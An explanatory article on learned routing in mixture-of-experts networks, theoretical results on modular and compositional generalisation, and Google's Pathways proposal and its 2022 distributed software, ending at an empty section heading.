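# Learned routing between expert subnetworks and Google's Pathways proposal

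## Experts, routers and what it means to generalise

A neural network computes an output from an input using a large set of adjustable numbers, its weights. During training, a program feeds the network examples and shifts each weight slightly in whichever direction reduces the error. A dense model uses all of its weights on every input, while a sparse model uses only some of them on each input. Sparse models are usually built by dividing part of the network into subnetworks with separate weights, called experts or modules, and adding a small component, the router, that selects which experts process each input. A layer or model that combines the experts' outputs, weighted by the router, is called a mixture of experts.

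People build networks from routed experts for two reasons. A sparse model can store a great deal while doing little arithmetic per input, and people hope that a network made of specialised parts will generalise better to things it was not trained on. Google's Pathways proposal, which Jeff Dean set out between 2019 and 2021, combined both aims. It described one very large sparse network that would do thousands or millions of tasks and learn new ones from few examples. Evidence that sparse models save computation is not evidence that they generalise better, though the two claims are easily confused.

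Routing clearly saves computation by using only some of a model's weights for each token (a word or piece of a word, the unit a language model reads and writes). OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the larger of its two models has 116.8 billion weights, of which 5.1 billion are active on each token. *Kimi K3* (2026) describes a model from the Chinese company Moonshot with 2.8 trillion weights, of which 104 billion, or under 4 per cent, are active on each token.

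### How a router picks experts

A language model of the current kind turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes that list through a stack of layers. Each layer contains a block that processes every token separately, and in a mixture of experts a set of parallel experts takes the place of that block. Write x for the list of numbers that arrives, f_i(x) for the output of expert i, and g_i(x) for the weight that the router gives to expert i. The output of the layer is then

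y = Σ g_i(x) f_i(x),

the sum, over all the experts, of each one's output times its weight. Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues (2017), in *Outrageously Large Neural Networks*, use this formula and point out where the saving comes from: wherever g_i(x) is zero, nobody needs to compute f_i(x).

The router usually just multiplies x by a table of learned numbers to get one score per expert. *When Are Experts Misrouted?* (2026) describes this as the standard design in open-weight language models, whose weights anyone can download. In gpt-oss-120b, x has 2,880 entries and each layer has 128 experts, so the table holds about 370,000 numbers, while each expert has roughly 25 million weights.

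Top-k selection keeps the k highest scores and drops the rest. The softmax function then turns the remaining scores into positive weights that add up to one. It raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of the results. Suppose a layer has four experts with router scores of 2.0, 1.0, 0.1 and −1.0.

| Expert | Score | e to the power of the score | Weight if all four run | Weight if only the top two run |
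|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 7.39 | 0.64 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 2.72 | 0.23 | 0.27 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 1.11 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 4 | −1.0 | 0.37 | 0.03 | 0 |

With k = 2, the first expert's weight is 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or about 0.73, and the second's is about 0.27. Experts 3 and 4 do no work at all. If expert 1 outputs the number 10 and expert 2 outputs 20, the layer outputs 0.73 × 10 + 0.27 × 20, about 12.7. (Real experts output lists of numbers, and the same sum applies to each entry.)

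The gpt-oss models follow this recipe with k = 4, but other models vary it. *GC-MoE K3* (2026), a technical paper on running Kimi K3, describes a router that squashes each score separately into the range from 0 to 1, adds a correction for each expert, and picks the top 16 of 896 experts. It then rescales the squashed scores of those 16 to sum to one. Ignoring the corrections, scores of 2.0 and 1.0 would give weights of about 0.55 and 0.45, a more even blend than softmax gives. Kimi K3 also has two shared experts, which process every token regardless of routing.

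This process repeats at every layer that has experts, and the sequence of experts an input passes through is its path. *Expert Selections In MoE Models Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (2026) explains that the smaller gpt-oss model has 24 layers and picks 4 of 32 experts in each, which makes 35,960 possible selections in a single layer. Across all 24 layers there are about 10^109 possible paths, and training can cover only a tiny fraction of them.

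### Hard and soft routing

The last two columns of the table show the difference between soft and hard routing. Soft routing runs all the experts and blends their outputs by weight, while hard routing runs only the experts it selects. *Modular Deep Learning*, a survey by Pfeiffer, Ruder and colleagues (2023), places top-k selection between the two because it blends the outputs of the experts it keeps. But the experts it drops are neither run nor updated on that input, as in hard routing.

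Soft routing is the easier of the two to train. A small change to any router weight produces a small change in the output, so ordinary gradient descent works. But every expert runs on every input, so computation grows roughly in proportion to the number of experts, as Li (2026) notes in *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models*. Every training example also changes every expert, if only slightly, which makes it harder for the experts to specialise.

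Hard routing has the opposite problem. If expert 3's score in the example rises from 0.1 to 0.2, the same two experts are still chosen and the output doesn't change. The slope is therefore zero, which gives training no information about how to adjust the score. Pfeiffer and colleagues list several ways round this, including reinforcement learning, which rewards the router for choices that turned out well, and evolutionary search, which mutates the choices and keeps the better ones.

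Top-k selection only partly solves this problem. The weights 0.73 and 0.27 depend smoothly on the two selected scores, so training can shift the balance between experts 1 and 2. This requires k to be greater than one, because a single selected expert has a softmax weight of exactly 1 whatever its score. The output still jumps if expert 3's score overtakes expert 2's. Shazeer and colleagues call these jumps "theoretically scary" but had not seen them cause problems in practice.

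What seems to me the more serious gap concerns the experts that lose.

The error on a token depends only on the experts that ran, so it doesn't show whether another expert would have done better. A router can therefore keep choosing the experts it chose early in training. In the extreme case, called collapse, it sends nearly all inputs to one or a few experts. Shazeer and colleagues add random noise to the router's scores before it picks experts, which helps spread inputs across them. Methods that do this are called load balancing.

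### Tokens, examples and tasks

Routers also differ in what they route. Most large language models route each token separately, so in the sentence "the bank raised its rates", the words "bank" and "rates" may go to different experts in the same layer. A router can instead make one decision for a whole example. Pfeiffer and colleagues describe a translation system that averages the number lists of all the tokens in a sentence and uses that average to choose experts for the entire sentence. A router can also use a task label, so that every input marked "translate into Swahili" takes the same path.

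A task label gives the router information that a single token cannot, and Pfeiffer and colleagues report that routing by such information tends to be more robust than routing by individual examples. It is difficult to use for new tasks, though, because a new task has either no label or one the router has never trained on. Some systems use a separate classifier to guess the task first.

The router does not have to be learned. An engineer who has one module for dialogue and another for Swahili can connect the two to get dialogue in Swahili. Learned routing is for cases where nobody knows in advance how best to divide the work between modules. There are usually many reasonable divisions, and minimising training error alone may not lead to the one a person would have chosen.

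### Three meanings of generalisation

Generalising means doing well on something outside the training data, but the word covers at least three abilities, and a network can have one without the others.

The most familiar form of generalisation is handling new examples of a known task. For example, a network trained on labelled photographs of cats and dogs classifies a photograph of a cat it has not seen. Researchers measure this ability by testing the network on data held back from training, which normally resembles the training data.

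Learning a new task from few examples is a harder kind of generalisation. A trained network might get ten labelled photographs of foxes and then have to recognise foxes in new photographs. If the network has experts, it could in principle reuse the ones that detect fur and ears, and adjust only the router or one small new module. Pfeiffer and colleagues give such local updates as a reason to expect modular networks to need fewer examples.

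The remaining ability is handling a new combination of known skills, or data that differs from the training data. Pfeiffer and colleagues call both systematic generalisation. Their example of a new combination is dependency parsing, or marking which word in a sentence depends on which, in Guaraní, a South American language with no annotated data for the task. Engineers train one module on unannotated Guaraní text and another on unannotated text in a language that also has annotated sentences. They freeze the second language's module, train a parsing module on top of it, and then replace the second language's module with the Guaraní one. The network can then parse Guaraní without being trained on any parsed Guaraní sentences. People chose the modules in this example, whereas a learned router would have to learn both the division into modules and the swap by itself.

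Data shifts when, for example, a network trained on street scenes in daylight has to work at night. If the change affects only what some modules handle, only those modules need retraining. This requires the modules to correspond to things that change separately in the world, and a modular network isn't guaranteed to divide its work that way.

### Transfer, interference and forgetting

Whether a network can do any of this depends a good deal on how its tasks share weights. Transfer is improvement on one task from training on another, as when practice at translating Spanish makes a network better at translating Portuguese. Interference is harm to one task from training shared weights on another. For example, if a network flags words for dangerous substances in both English and German, the two languages' examples of "gift" push the shared weights in opposite directions, because the word means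 a present in English and poison in German. Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of an earlier skill when a network trains on something new, as when a network that reads handwritten digits trains for a week on letters alone and can no longer read digits.

Transfer and interference both come from sharing weights between tasks. *Routing Networks and the Challenges of Modular and Compositional Computation* (Rosenbaum, Cases and colleagues, 2019) describes how sharing more weights lets each weight train on more data but also gives the tasks more chances to cancel each other's updates. A dense model shares all its weights, while a set of separate networks shares none, which avoids interference but also prevents transfer. A router that learns well can send Spanish and Portuguese to the same expert and the German and English senses of "gift" to different ones. Rosenbaum and colleagues argue that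 soft routing does this less well because it reduces sharing without eliminating it.

Experts can also reduce forgetting, since an expert that receives no letters does not change while the network learns letters. The protection is incomplete because the router keeps learning and may start to send digits to the wrong expert, even if the one that handles them is intact.

### The mixtures of experts of 1991

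The first mixtures of experts were designed to reduce interference between subtasks. *Adaptive Mixtures of Local Experts*, published in 1991 by Robert Jacobs, Jordan and colleagues, argued that this interference makes a single network trained on several subtasks learn slowly and generalise poorly. It proposed several expert networks and a "gating network", the ancestor of today's router. When the output is wrong, training mainly adjusts the experts responsible for that case and the gating network. Jacobs and his co-author Geoffrey Hinton had presented the idea at a summer school in 1988. John Hampshire and Alex Waibel described a similar system in 1989 for problems where the division into subtasks was known beforehand, whereas the 1991 system had to learn the division.

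Much of the paper concerns how to measure error so that experts specialise. Suppose the right answer is 10, and two experts with equal weights output 6 and 14. Their blended output is 10, so its error is zero and training changes neither expert, although both are wrong. Jacobs and colleagues instead measured each expert's error separately and averaged the results by weight. Each expert is off by 4, giving a squared error of 16, so training moves each one towards 10 independently. The gating network shifts weight towards any expert whose error is below the weighted average. Their experiments used a refinement of this measure that trains the best-fitting expert fastest.

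The researchers tested the design on four vowels, using recordings of 50 speakers for training and 25 others for testing. Mixtures of four or eight very simple experts reached the target error in about 1,100 passes through the data, while ordinary networks of similar size needed 2,200 to 2,400. The mixtures generalised no better, as every system classified 90 per cent of the test cases correctly. The researchers attributed the identical scores to a data set that did not reveal small differences between systems. Only two or three experts in each mixture ended up handling a real share of the cases.

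A harder test in *Evaluation of Adaptive Mixtures of Competing Experts* (Nowlan and Hinton, 1991) did show a difference. The task was to classify ten vowels spoken by people who were absent from the training data. Given only two sound frequencies per vowel, the mixtures misclassified 15.1 per cent of cases and single networks 23.3 per cent. The single networks did worse on their training data than the mixtures did on new speakers, so they had not merely memorised that data. This is generalisation to new examples of a known task, on a small problem.

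None of these networks saved computation, because all the experts ran on every input. The sparse layer of 2017 kept the weighted sum but limited it to the top k experts. Hinton and Jeff Dean co-wrote the paper that introduced it.

Nowlan and Hinton also ran a small trial that was closer to learning from few examples. They trained a mixture whose gating network received the speaker's identity, and it came to group the speakers roughly into men, women and children. For each new speaker, they used three recorded vowels to pick the most suitable expert, then tested that expert on the speaker's other 17 recordings. The error rate was 6.4 per cent. Adapting to a new speaker only required choosing an expert, with no change to any expert's weights. However, a new voice is a much smaller step than a new task, and the experimenters' procedure chose the expert, whereas a learned router would have to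 do so without that procedure.

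## Why routing could help a model handle new tasks

Researchers hope that a routed network can handle a new task just by choosing among its existing experts, as it did for a new speaker in Nowlan and Hinton's trial. Suppose a network has trained on English questions about photographs and on questions about written texts, some of them in Swahili. It then gets a question in Swahili about a photograph. If one expert handles photographs and another handles Swahili, the network only needs to route the question through both, without any new weights.

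This argument has four premises and needs all of them.

1. Tasks share reusable parts. If they had nothing in common, a routed network would just be a set of separate networks stored together, with nothing to reuse for a new task.
2. Training can put each part in its own module. Otherwise one module might hold both Swahili and the skill of finding answers in a text, and no choice of path would give the Swahili without the rest.
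3. The router can tell which modules a new input needs. If it can't, the right modules exist but the input goes elsewhere. No training example showed where a Swahili question about a photograph should go.
4. Modules still work in combinations that training never used. If the Swahili module has only ever received lists of numbers made from text, it may produce nonsense when the list comes from the photograph module, even though the path is correct.

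Whether tasks share parts depends on the tasks. The other premises depend on what training does, and most of the theory is weaker there.

### Counting the paths

A network with three layers of ten modules, where each task uses one module per layer, has only 30 modules but 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 paths. Ten training tasks can cover every module if the first uses module 1 in each layer, the second uses module 2, and so on. The other 990 paths combine trained modules in ways that no task has used. A fourth layer would add ten modules and multiply the number of paths by ten.

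The number of paths is only the number of ways the experts can be combined. A network with random weights also has 1,000 paths, all of them useless. If exactly one path solves a new task, a router that picks at random will find it one time in a thousand. Adding layers makes more tasks possible in principle, but it also adds wrong paths that the router could choose.

Someone could instead try all 1,000 paths on labelled examples of the new task. Suppose the answers are yes or no and the wrong paths give random answers. Each wrong path has a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting ten examples right, so after ten examples about one wrong path will still look perfect. After 20 examples, the chance that any wrong path looks perfect is about one in a thousand. The search therefore needs few examples, but it has to test 1,000 paths. A router needs a different ability, because it must predict the path from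 the input without this search.

### How modules could reduce the need for data

Another argument for modules is that they could reduce the amount of training data needed. Learning an arbitrary function by sampling every combination of ten values per input takes 100 examples for two inputs and a million for six. But if the function is known to be a sum of six functions of one input each, about 60 examples might be enough.

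Boopathy, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Breaking Neural Network Scaling Laws with Modularity*, turn this intuition into a theorem. They consider tasks of the form

y(x) = (1/√k) Σ y_j(U_jᵀx),

where the input x has m dimensions, meaning quantities that can vary separately. Each U_j reduces the input to b numbers, with b small, and y_j is a function of those b numbers alone. The k results are then added up. The modular network has the same form, and each of its modules can be any kind of network.

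The analysis treats a network's output as a linear function of its weights, a common simplification. For an ordinary network, the number of free quantities in the function to be learned grows roughly as Ω^(2m), where m is the number of input dimensions and Ω is a constant. The researchers' experiments gave Ω a value of 1.57, so each extra input dimension multiplies this number by about 2.5, and ten extra dimensions multiply it by about 8,000. The number of training examples needed also grows exponentially. This growth is partly assumed, since the researchers chose the formula to agree with earlier results, but ordinary networks trained on inputs of up to nine dimensions followed the predicted trends fairly well.

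For the modular network, b replaces m in the exponent, and b stays fixed as the input grows. Boopathy and colleagues conclude that the number of examples needed is independent of the input's dimension. More exactly, when there are more training examples than weights, the number needed depends only on the number of weights. But the proof also assumes more than m × b weights, so the number of examples still rises in proportion to the dimension. That would still be far fewer examples than exponential growth would require.

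The theorem assumes that the network has the right form for the task and that training finds the best fit, but not that anyone has already found the right modules. In the simplified model, the modules' weights appear only as totals across all modules, so the result can't show whether each module has learned one part of the task.

Boopathy and colleagues accept that ordinary training often fails to achieve this, so they propose a learning rule to run before it. The rule starts with a random guess at one U_j and measures how large the weights would have to be to fit the training data through that guess. The measure is yᵀK⁻¹y, where y lists the correct answers and K contains the similarity of each pair of examples as seen through the guess. A wrong guess tends to need large weights, because examples that look alike through it can have very different answers. Gradient descent then adjusts the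 guess to reduce yᵀK⁻¹y. Repeating this from different random starts gives every module a starting point, and ordinary training then adjusts all the weights.

The researchers tested the rule on sums of sine waves and on photographs. For the photographs, they joined several small pictures into one input and had the model assign each picture to one of ten classes, such as cat, aeroplane and ship. In one version, the test used only combinations of classes that had not appeared in training. The table gives results for a nonlinear sine-wave task and for inputs of six photographs.

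| Network | Sine-wave error | Accuracy, combinations may repeat | Accuracy, new combinations only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.302 | 42.9% | 42.6% |
| Modular, random start | 0.555 | 45.7% | 45.3% |
| Modular, with the learning rule | 0.393 | 50.5% | 49.9% |

The learning rule improved the results in every column. But every network, including the ordinary one, scored less than one percentage point lower on new combinations. So the modular network's lead seems to come mostly from recognising single photographs better, and hardly at all from a special ability to recombine.

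On the original sine-wave task, the ordinary network did better than the randomly initialized modular network, so modules gave no advantage until the learning rule provided good starting points. With the rule, the learned U_j lined up with the true ones. However, the researchers helped the rule considerably by tailoring the measure of similarity to each task. For the photographs, they also made all 32 modules share the same weights, because every part of that task was the same job. The number of examples needed still rose with dimension, which they attribute to the difficulty of training modular networks.

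None of these networks has a router. Every module runs on every input, and the outputs are summed. Boopathy and colleagues expect a similar analysis to favour routing when it lets modules work on small parts of the input, but they haven't proved this.

### Many tasks over many paths

*Provable Pathways* (Li and Oymak, 2023) gives each task its own path. Its setting comes from the Pathways proposal and related systems such as muNet, in which Google researchers evolved a path for each task. There are T training tasks with N examples each, and the network has L layers. Each task uses one module per layer and its own small predictor, called a head. Training optimizes the modules' weights, the paths and the heads together to minimize the total training error.

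Their main theorem limits the excess error, which is how much worse the trained network does on new examples of the training tasks than the best network of this design could. Averaged over the tasks, and ignoring constants and some smaller factors,

excess error ≲ G_N(H) + Σ √K̂_ℓ · G_NT(Ψ_ℓ) + √( log|A| / N + log(2/δ) / (NT) ).

G_n measures how closely a set of functions can match pure noise on n examples, and it shrinks roughly as the square root of the number of weights divided by n. G_N(H) is the part of the bound that comes from learning a head, and each task has only its own N examples for that. The sum is the part that comes from learning the modules. The modules are learned from all NT examples, which is why training on many tasks helps. K̂_ℓ is the number of modules that the tasks use in layer ℓ, and Ψ_ℓ is the set of functions such a module could compute. The last square root contains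 a term for choosing a path from the set A of all paths, plus a small term for δ, the chance that the bound fails.

The path term stays small because it depends on the logarithm of the number of paths. The 30-module network has 1,000 paths, and the natural logarithm of 1,000 is 6.9, so each task needs about as much data to choose a path as to learn seven more weights. With a million paths, the equivalent would be about 14 weights. The theorem therefore supports the idea that a network can offer many paths without needing much more data. But it assumes that training finds the best combination of weights and paths, and Li and Oymak leave open whether any efficient algorithm can do that.

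They also compared three designs on artificial linear tasks. In the basic setup, 400 tasks fell into 40 groups, with ten examples per task and 32 input numbers per example. By their formulas, a single shared module with a larger head for each task needs 3,456 weights, a separate module for each group needs 3,360, and a shared module followed by a small module for each group needs 1,696. This last design had the lowest error in their tests, as the theory predicts. But the researchers had generated the tasks from a network of that same shape, and in this comparison they gave every method the group assignments.

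### Adapting to a new task

For a new task with M examples, Li and Oymak freeze the modules, then search for the best path and train a new head. The bound becomes

excess error ≲ Bias + √( log(2|A|/δ) / M ) + G_M(H_new).

The last two terms are the errors from choosing a path and learning a head, and both shrink as M grows. Bias is the gap between the best available path through the frozen modules and the best network of the same design trained for the new task with unlimited data. More examples of the new task don't reduce it. How well the model adapts therefore depends on whether suitable modules already exist. If they do, it needs few examples of the new task.

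Li and Oymak also prove a theorem that limits this gap for linear modules. It requires varied training tasks on every path in use, and the correct path for each task must be known during training. It also assumes that the new task's path is drawn at random from the paths of the training tasks. This is a strong restriction, because the new task then never needs a new combination of modules. The theorem therefore doesn't support the hope that a model could use the 990 untrained paths in the earlier example for new tasks.

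Li and Oymak show with a counterexample that the requirement to know the correct paths is hard to drop. Their example has four groups of tasks, A, B, C and D, and two modules, each with room for two groups. The true division puts A with B and C with D, but training could put A with C and B with D and still fit every training task perfectly. The model would then fail on a new task that mixes A and B, because neither module holds both. Its error on that task stays above a fixed level however many examples there are, in training or afterwards, and approaches half of the variation to be predicted as the groups become more complex.

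The training error is zero under both divisions, so it gives no reason to prefer the right one.

Li and Oymak tried learning the groups, using 500 tasks in 50 groups. They first trained an ordinary shared network, then clustered the tasks by the weights it had learned for them. With at least 60 examples per task, this sorted every task correctly. But they had to make tasks in the same group more alike, because randomly generated tasks were hard to group even using their true weights.

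### When training can find the right modules

More recently, Schug, Kobayashi and colleagues studied theoretically what the training data must contain for the right modules to emerge (*Discovering Modular Solutions That Generalize Compositionally*, 2023). In their setup, a "teacher" network creates each task by blending the weights of a few modules, and a "student" network of the same design sees only the inputs and outputs. They prove that, under certain conditions, a student that fits its training tasks perfectly will also solve every other combination of the modules.

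Every module must appear in training, but this is not enough. Suppose the teacher has six modules, and the training tasks combine 1 with 2, 2 with 3, 4 with 5, and 5 with 6. The student can fit all of these and still fail on a new task that combines 1 with 6. Blending adds the weights of matching units, and the student may have arranged the units differently in modules 1 to 3 than in modules 4 to 6. Adding tasks that combine 3 with 4 fixes this by making the arrangement consistent across all six modules. Three tasks from each of the five pairs are then enough, given unlimited examples of each task. In general, the number of tasks needed grows linearly with the number of modules, while the number of possible combinations grows exponentially.

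The student must also not be too large. With as many modules as training tasks, it could use one module per task and learn nothing that the tasks share. In the experiments, a little spare capacity helped. But when each task either used a module or left it out, students with more than twice as many modules as the teacher were worse at recovering the teacher's modules. This matters in practice because nobody knows how many modules a real collection of tasks needs.

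When training covered all the modules, the modular students did well on new combinations and two ordinary designs failed. When training left out a module, the modular students did worse than the ordinary ones. Schug and colleagues can't guarantee that gradient descent will reach the right solution, even when that solution is the best one available.

Yuanpeng Li's *A Theoretical Analysis of Provable Compositional Generalization in Neural Networks* (2025) proves a necessary and sufficient condition for compositional generalization, under a definition in which each module's test inputs have already occurred in training. The network's structure must match the task's true structure, and each module's output must carry exactly the information required. The paper's example uses three inputs, each 0 or 1. One module reports whether the first two differ, and a second reports whether that result differs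 from the third input. Training covers all eight cases except 100 and 110.

For 100, the first module should output 1, so the second receives 1 and 0. The second module received the same pair in the training case 010, so it gives the right answer. But if the first module uses different codes for 10 and 01, the second has never received the code for 10 together with a 0, and nothing guarantees its answer. The extra code does no harm in training, which is why Li recommends a penalty on redundant information. A designer who already knows how the task divides up has to supply the matching structure.

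Networks generalise well when people supply knowledge of how a task divides into parts. For example, *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* (2025) describes a network with a separate module for each of two inputs. The network learned a bell-shaped function and stayed almost as accurate in a region left out of training, where two networks without separate modules did noticeably worse.

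Without such help, a network may not use the reusable part of a task. *On The Specialization of Neural Modules* (2024) analyses linear networks whose inputs mix reusable features with others that don't recombine, such as a tag unique to each item. The networks don't learn to rely on the reusable features alone, so they fail on new combinations. *Exploring Synchrony for Communication in Modular Neural Networks* (2026) still treats the problem as unsolved, because learned modules may not match a task's structure even when the task is clearly modular.

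### Working in new combinations

Good modules also need to be trained to work together. In *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules*, Kong, Liu and colleagues (2026) study this in the written reasoning of language models. Their modules are reasoning steps, not subnetworks. Some are skills, such as applying a rule, and others are routing steps that decide which earlier result to use next. The researchers prove that, under certain conditions, these modules can be identified from training data, and that they then work in new combinations if every local connection between them occurred somewhere in training.

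If the same condition applied to the 30-module network, covering each module once would not be enough. There are 100 possible connections between modules in the first and second layers, and another 100 between the second and third. Each task trains one connection from each set, so covering them all takes at least 100 tasks. That is ten times as many as it takes to cover the modules, but a tenth of the 1,000 paths.

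Kong and colleagues tested language models on chains of text transformations. When they withheld a skill or a routing step from reinforcement learning, practising it in isolation afterwards did not make up for the omission. The models had to practise it as part of a chain.

### Choosing the path

The methods that choose modules for a new task do so using examples of that task. Li and Oymak search the paths using M labelled examples, and Schug and colleagues fit the blend of modules to demonstrations. Choosing modules is harder for a learned router that receives only the input, and a very flexible router can overfit by learning choices that suit only the training tasks.

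In *Task Generalization With AutoRegressive Compositional Structure*, Abedsoltan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) calculate how many examples a model might need to learn the choice. Each of their tasks has T steps with D options per step, which gives D^T possible tasks. They prove that some learner can handle nearly any of these after training on D ln(100DT) tasks chosen at random. With ten options and three steps, that is 81 tasks out of 1,000. Randomly chosen tasks repeat some options, so it takes about 81 of them to be confident of seeing all 30 options, ten for each step. The logarithm in the formula accounts for this repetition.

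The learner then needs demonstrations of the new task to work out which options the task uses. In the easiest case, where the options never look alike, the formula gives 21 demonstrations, each showing the result of every step. The theorem also assumes unlimited examples of each training task. Abedsoltan and colleagues found that training on a badly chosen set of tasks can fail even if the set includes nearly all of them.

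Their experiments used Transformers, the standard design for language models, on a puzzle with 45 versions. In each version, the model must say whether two secret positions in a string of ten bits hold different values. Models that gave only the final answer did little better than chance on versions left out of training, however many others they had trained on. Models that also wrote out the intermediate step became nearly perfect as the number of training versions grew. These models generalised to new combinations without separate experts or a router, because the tasks had reusable steps and training showed those steps.

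## Google's Pathways: the proposal and what was built

The Pathways proposal is older than most of this theory. It began in *The Deep Learning Revolution and Its Implications for Computer Architecture* (Dean, 2019), a paper for a conference of chip designers. A new chip takes 18 to 24 months to design and install and must then stay useful for at least three years, so its designers have to guess what neural networks will look like two to five years ahead. Dean ended the paper with a sketch of a network that future chips might have to run. The sketch includes one diagram and no experiments, and the name Pathways dates from 2021.

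Saving computation was a large part of the argument for Pathways. A single network for a million tasks would need an impractical amount of computation if every request used all its weights. The computation used in a selection of important machine learning results had doubled about every 3.4 months, while ordinary processors were on course to take 20 years to double in speed. Google had once estimated that running its improved speech recognition on ordinary processors could require doubling the number of computers in its data centres.

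### The design of 2019

Dean wanted to combine three lines of research that had each worked separately. The first was the sparse mixture of experts, including the 2017 layer he had helped design. The second was architecture search, in which a program tries many network structures and keeps those that score best. The third was multi-task training, along with the related practice of training a network where data is plentiful and then adapting it to a task with little data. Most multi-task work had covered between a few and a few dozen related tasks, usually all in text or all in images. Dean's goal of thousands or millions of tasks went far beyond that evidence.

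The diagram shows a network of many boxes, which Dean calls components. Most are experts in the usual sense, but the design restricts them much less than a current language model restricts its experts. For instance, they can differ in structure, so a component for photographs might have twenty layers and a component for dates only one.

People can set the connections between components by hand, or the system can learn them in training. An engineer who knows that all recorded speech needs cleaning up could connect the microphone input to a noise-removing component and let the system learn the later connections.

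Some of the components are routers, each of which selects the later components best suited to a task or an example, "based on observed behavior". The routers therefore choose the path one step at a time, as they do in a language model with a router in every layer.

Each component might also run its own small architecture search to adapt its structure to the data the routers send it. A component that receives mostly long documents could add a layer and keep it if the error falls.

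Finally, easy examples would use much less computation than hard ones, which Dean noted was unusual at the time. Top-k selection doesn't do this by itself, because it assigns every token the same number of experts.

### Following a new task

*Introducing Pathways*, the October 2021 Google blog post in which Dean named the proposal, suggests that a network that has learned to estimate the height of land from aerial images might use that skill to predict how flood water will flow over the same land. Suppose the network already does a thousand tasks, including height estimation, and receives 200 labelled examples of the flood task.

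1. An aerial photograph enters. Engineers have connected all images to a few components that detect edges and textures, so the first step needs no learned choice.
2. A router examines the output and picks a component further along. The component that estimates height has done well on similar photographs, so the router chooses it.
3. The next router sends the height estimates to a component that has learned something about movement downhill, perhaps from a task about avalanches. Hundreds of other components do nothing.
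4. A photograph of a flat field might be finished at this point. A steep valley full of buildings might pass through several more components.
5. Training compares the prediction with the correct answer and adjusts the network. Meanwhile, the components may test small changes to their own structure.

If this works, 200 examples could be enough, because the network only has to learn how to use skills it already has. Dean presents this as a hope, and it depends on all four premises of the general argument for routing. In particular, the components must work together in an order they have never trained in.

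The fifth step also hides most of the difficulty, because Dean doesn't explain what gets adjusted.

One gap in the proposal is how the routers would be trained. In the 2017 layer, gradient descent trains the router and the experts together. Dean describes that method with approval but doesn't say whether it would work for components with different structures and changing connections. "Observed behavior" could mean a component's past errors, a reward for good choices, or something else. Architecture search makes the problem harder because a component may change after the router has learned what it does well.

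The sketch also doesn't include a rule for adding components. The network could create a new one for the flood task or reuse existing ones. Adding a component for every task would reduce sharing between tasks and weaken transfer, while never adding any would mean that a million tasks have to fit into a fixed set of weights.

Old tasks have no explicit protection either. If training on floods changes the component that estimates height, its estimates might get better or worse for the original task and every other task that uses them. Freezing the component would prevent this damage, but would also stop later tasks from improving it. Google's muNet later offered one set of answers to these questions.

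### The announcement of 2021

The 2021 post was for a general audience and left out architecture search and the other mechanical details. Dean organised it around three complaints about existing AI systems and made a promise in response to each.

The first complaint was that most models were trained to do only one thing. Each model usually started from random numbers, which Dean compared to forgetting how to balance and leap every time you learn a new skill. He promised a single model that could do thousands or millions of things and combine its skills to learn new ones faster.

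He also complained that most models handled only one kind of input, such as text, images or speech. A Pathways model could take in all of them, so that the written word "leopard", the sound of someone saying it and a video of a leopard running would all activate the same internal concept. It might also handle more abstract data, such as climate measurements.

The remaining complaint was that most models were dense, meaning they used the whole network however simple the task. Pathways would activate only small parts of the network and learn which parts were good at which tasks. Dean compared this to the brain, which has nearly a hundred billion neurons but uses only a small fraction of them to read a sentence.

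Dean gave numbers only for this last promise. Google had built two very large sparse models, GShard and Switch Transformer, and he wrote that they used less than a tenth of the energy one would expect of dense models of similar size, while being as accurate as dense models. Much of that saving comes from using only some of the weights on each token. A stricter test would compare each sparse model with the dense model that reaches the same accuracy with the least energy, which might be far smaller. Dean didn't say which dense models he had in mind.

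The energy figure is about efficiency. The post contains no result for the claim that a routed network would learn new tasks from few examples.

### The software of 2022

The following year, Google researchers published a paper about a working system with the same name. *Pathways* (Barham, Chowdhery and colleagues, 2022) describes software that runs computations across thousands of TPUs, Google's chips for neural networks. Dean is a co-author, and the paper cites his 2021 post as a guide to what future models would need. The software is not a model, since it has no experts and learns nothing, and it runs dense networks as readily as sparse ones.

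Because the proposal and the system Google built are both called Pathways, a description of Pathways as a network of "dedicated expert nodes" is easy to misread. Dean wrote of "components" in 2019 and of parts of the model in 2021. Either can reasonably mean experts, although what each one is good at is supposed to emerge during training. In the 2022 paper, a node is a compiled function, a piece of a program that the system has translated into instructions for the chips.

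One short program in the paper shows the difference. It doubles the numbers 1 and 2 to get 2 and 4, then adds one to each to get 3 and 5. Separately, it halves the 2 and 4 and doubles the results, which gives 2 and 4 again. Each of these four steps is a node in a dataflow graph, a diagram in which arrows show which results each step needs. None of these nodes is an expert, and a single node can be far larger than an expert, since it can stand for a computation spread over thousands of chips.

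#### One controller for all the chips

At the time, most large training runs had every chip run the same program in lockstep. Each host computer ran its own copy of the program and sent instructions to the few chips attached to it. This is fast because the instructions travel only a short distance. This arrangement suits a dense model, where every chip does the same kind of work, but makes it awkward to give different chips different work, as a network of varied experts would require.

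The Pathways system has a single controller instead. One program describes the whole computation, and the system assigns its parts to chips. The chips are grouped into islands, with very fast connections within each island and a slower data-centre network linking the islands. The controller's instructions have to cross the slower network, which typically takes about ten times as long as sending them to a chip from its own host.

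The system makes up for this delay by preparing work early. Suppose a computation has three steps, A, B and C, on three different hosts, and each step takes 2 milliseconds to prepare and 1 millisecond to run. If each host waits for the previous host to prepare its step, the timetable looks like this.

| Step | Preparation, one after another | Run | Preparation, all at once | Run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
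| A | 0–2 ms | 2–3 ms | 0–2 ms | 2–3 ms |
| B | 2–4 ms | 4–5 ms | 0–2 ms | 3–4 ms |
| C | 4–6 ms | 6–7 ms | 0–2 ms | 4–5 ms |

Preparing everything at once saves 2 milliseconds here, and for a chain of 100 such steps it would cut the total from 201 milliseconds to 102. Barham and colleagues call this parallel asynchronous dispatch. It is possible because the sizes of every step's inputs and outputs are known in advance, so host C can reserve memory before A has produced anything.

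The system also has to prevent deadlock. A TPU runs one job at a time and can't interrupt it. If one chip starts program X while another starts program Y, and each needs the other to continue, both will wait forever. Each island therefore has a central scheduler that puts all the jobs in the same order on every chip.

#### What the measurements cover

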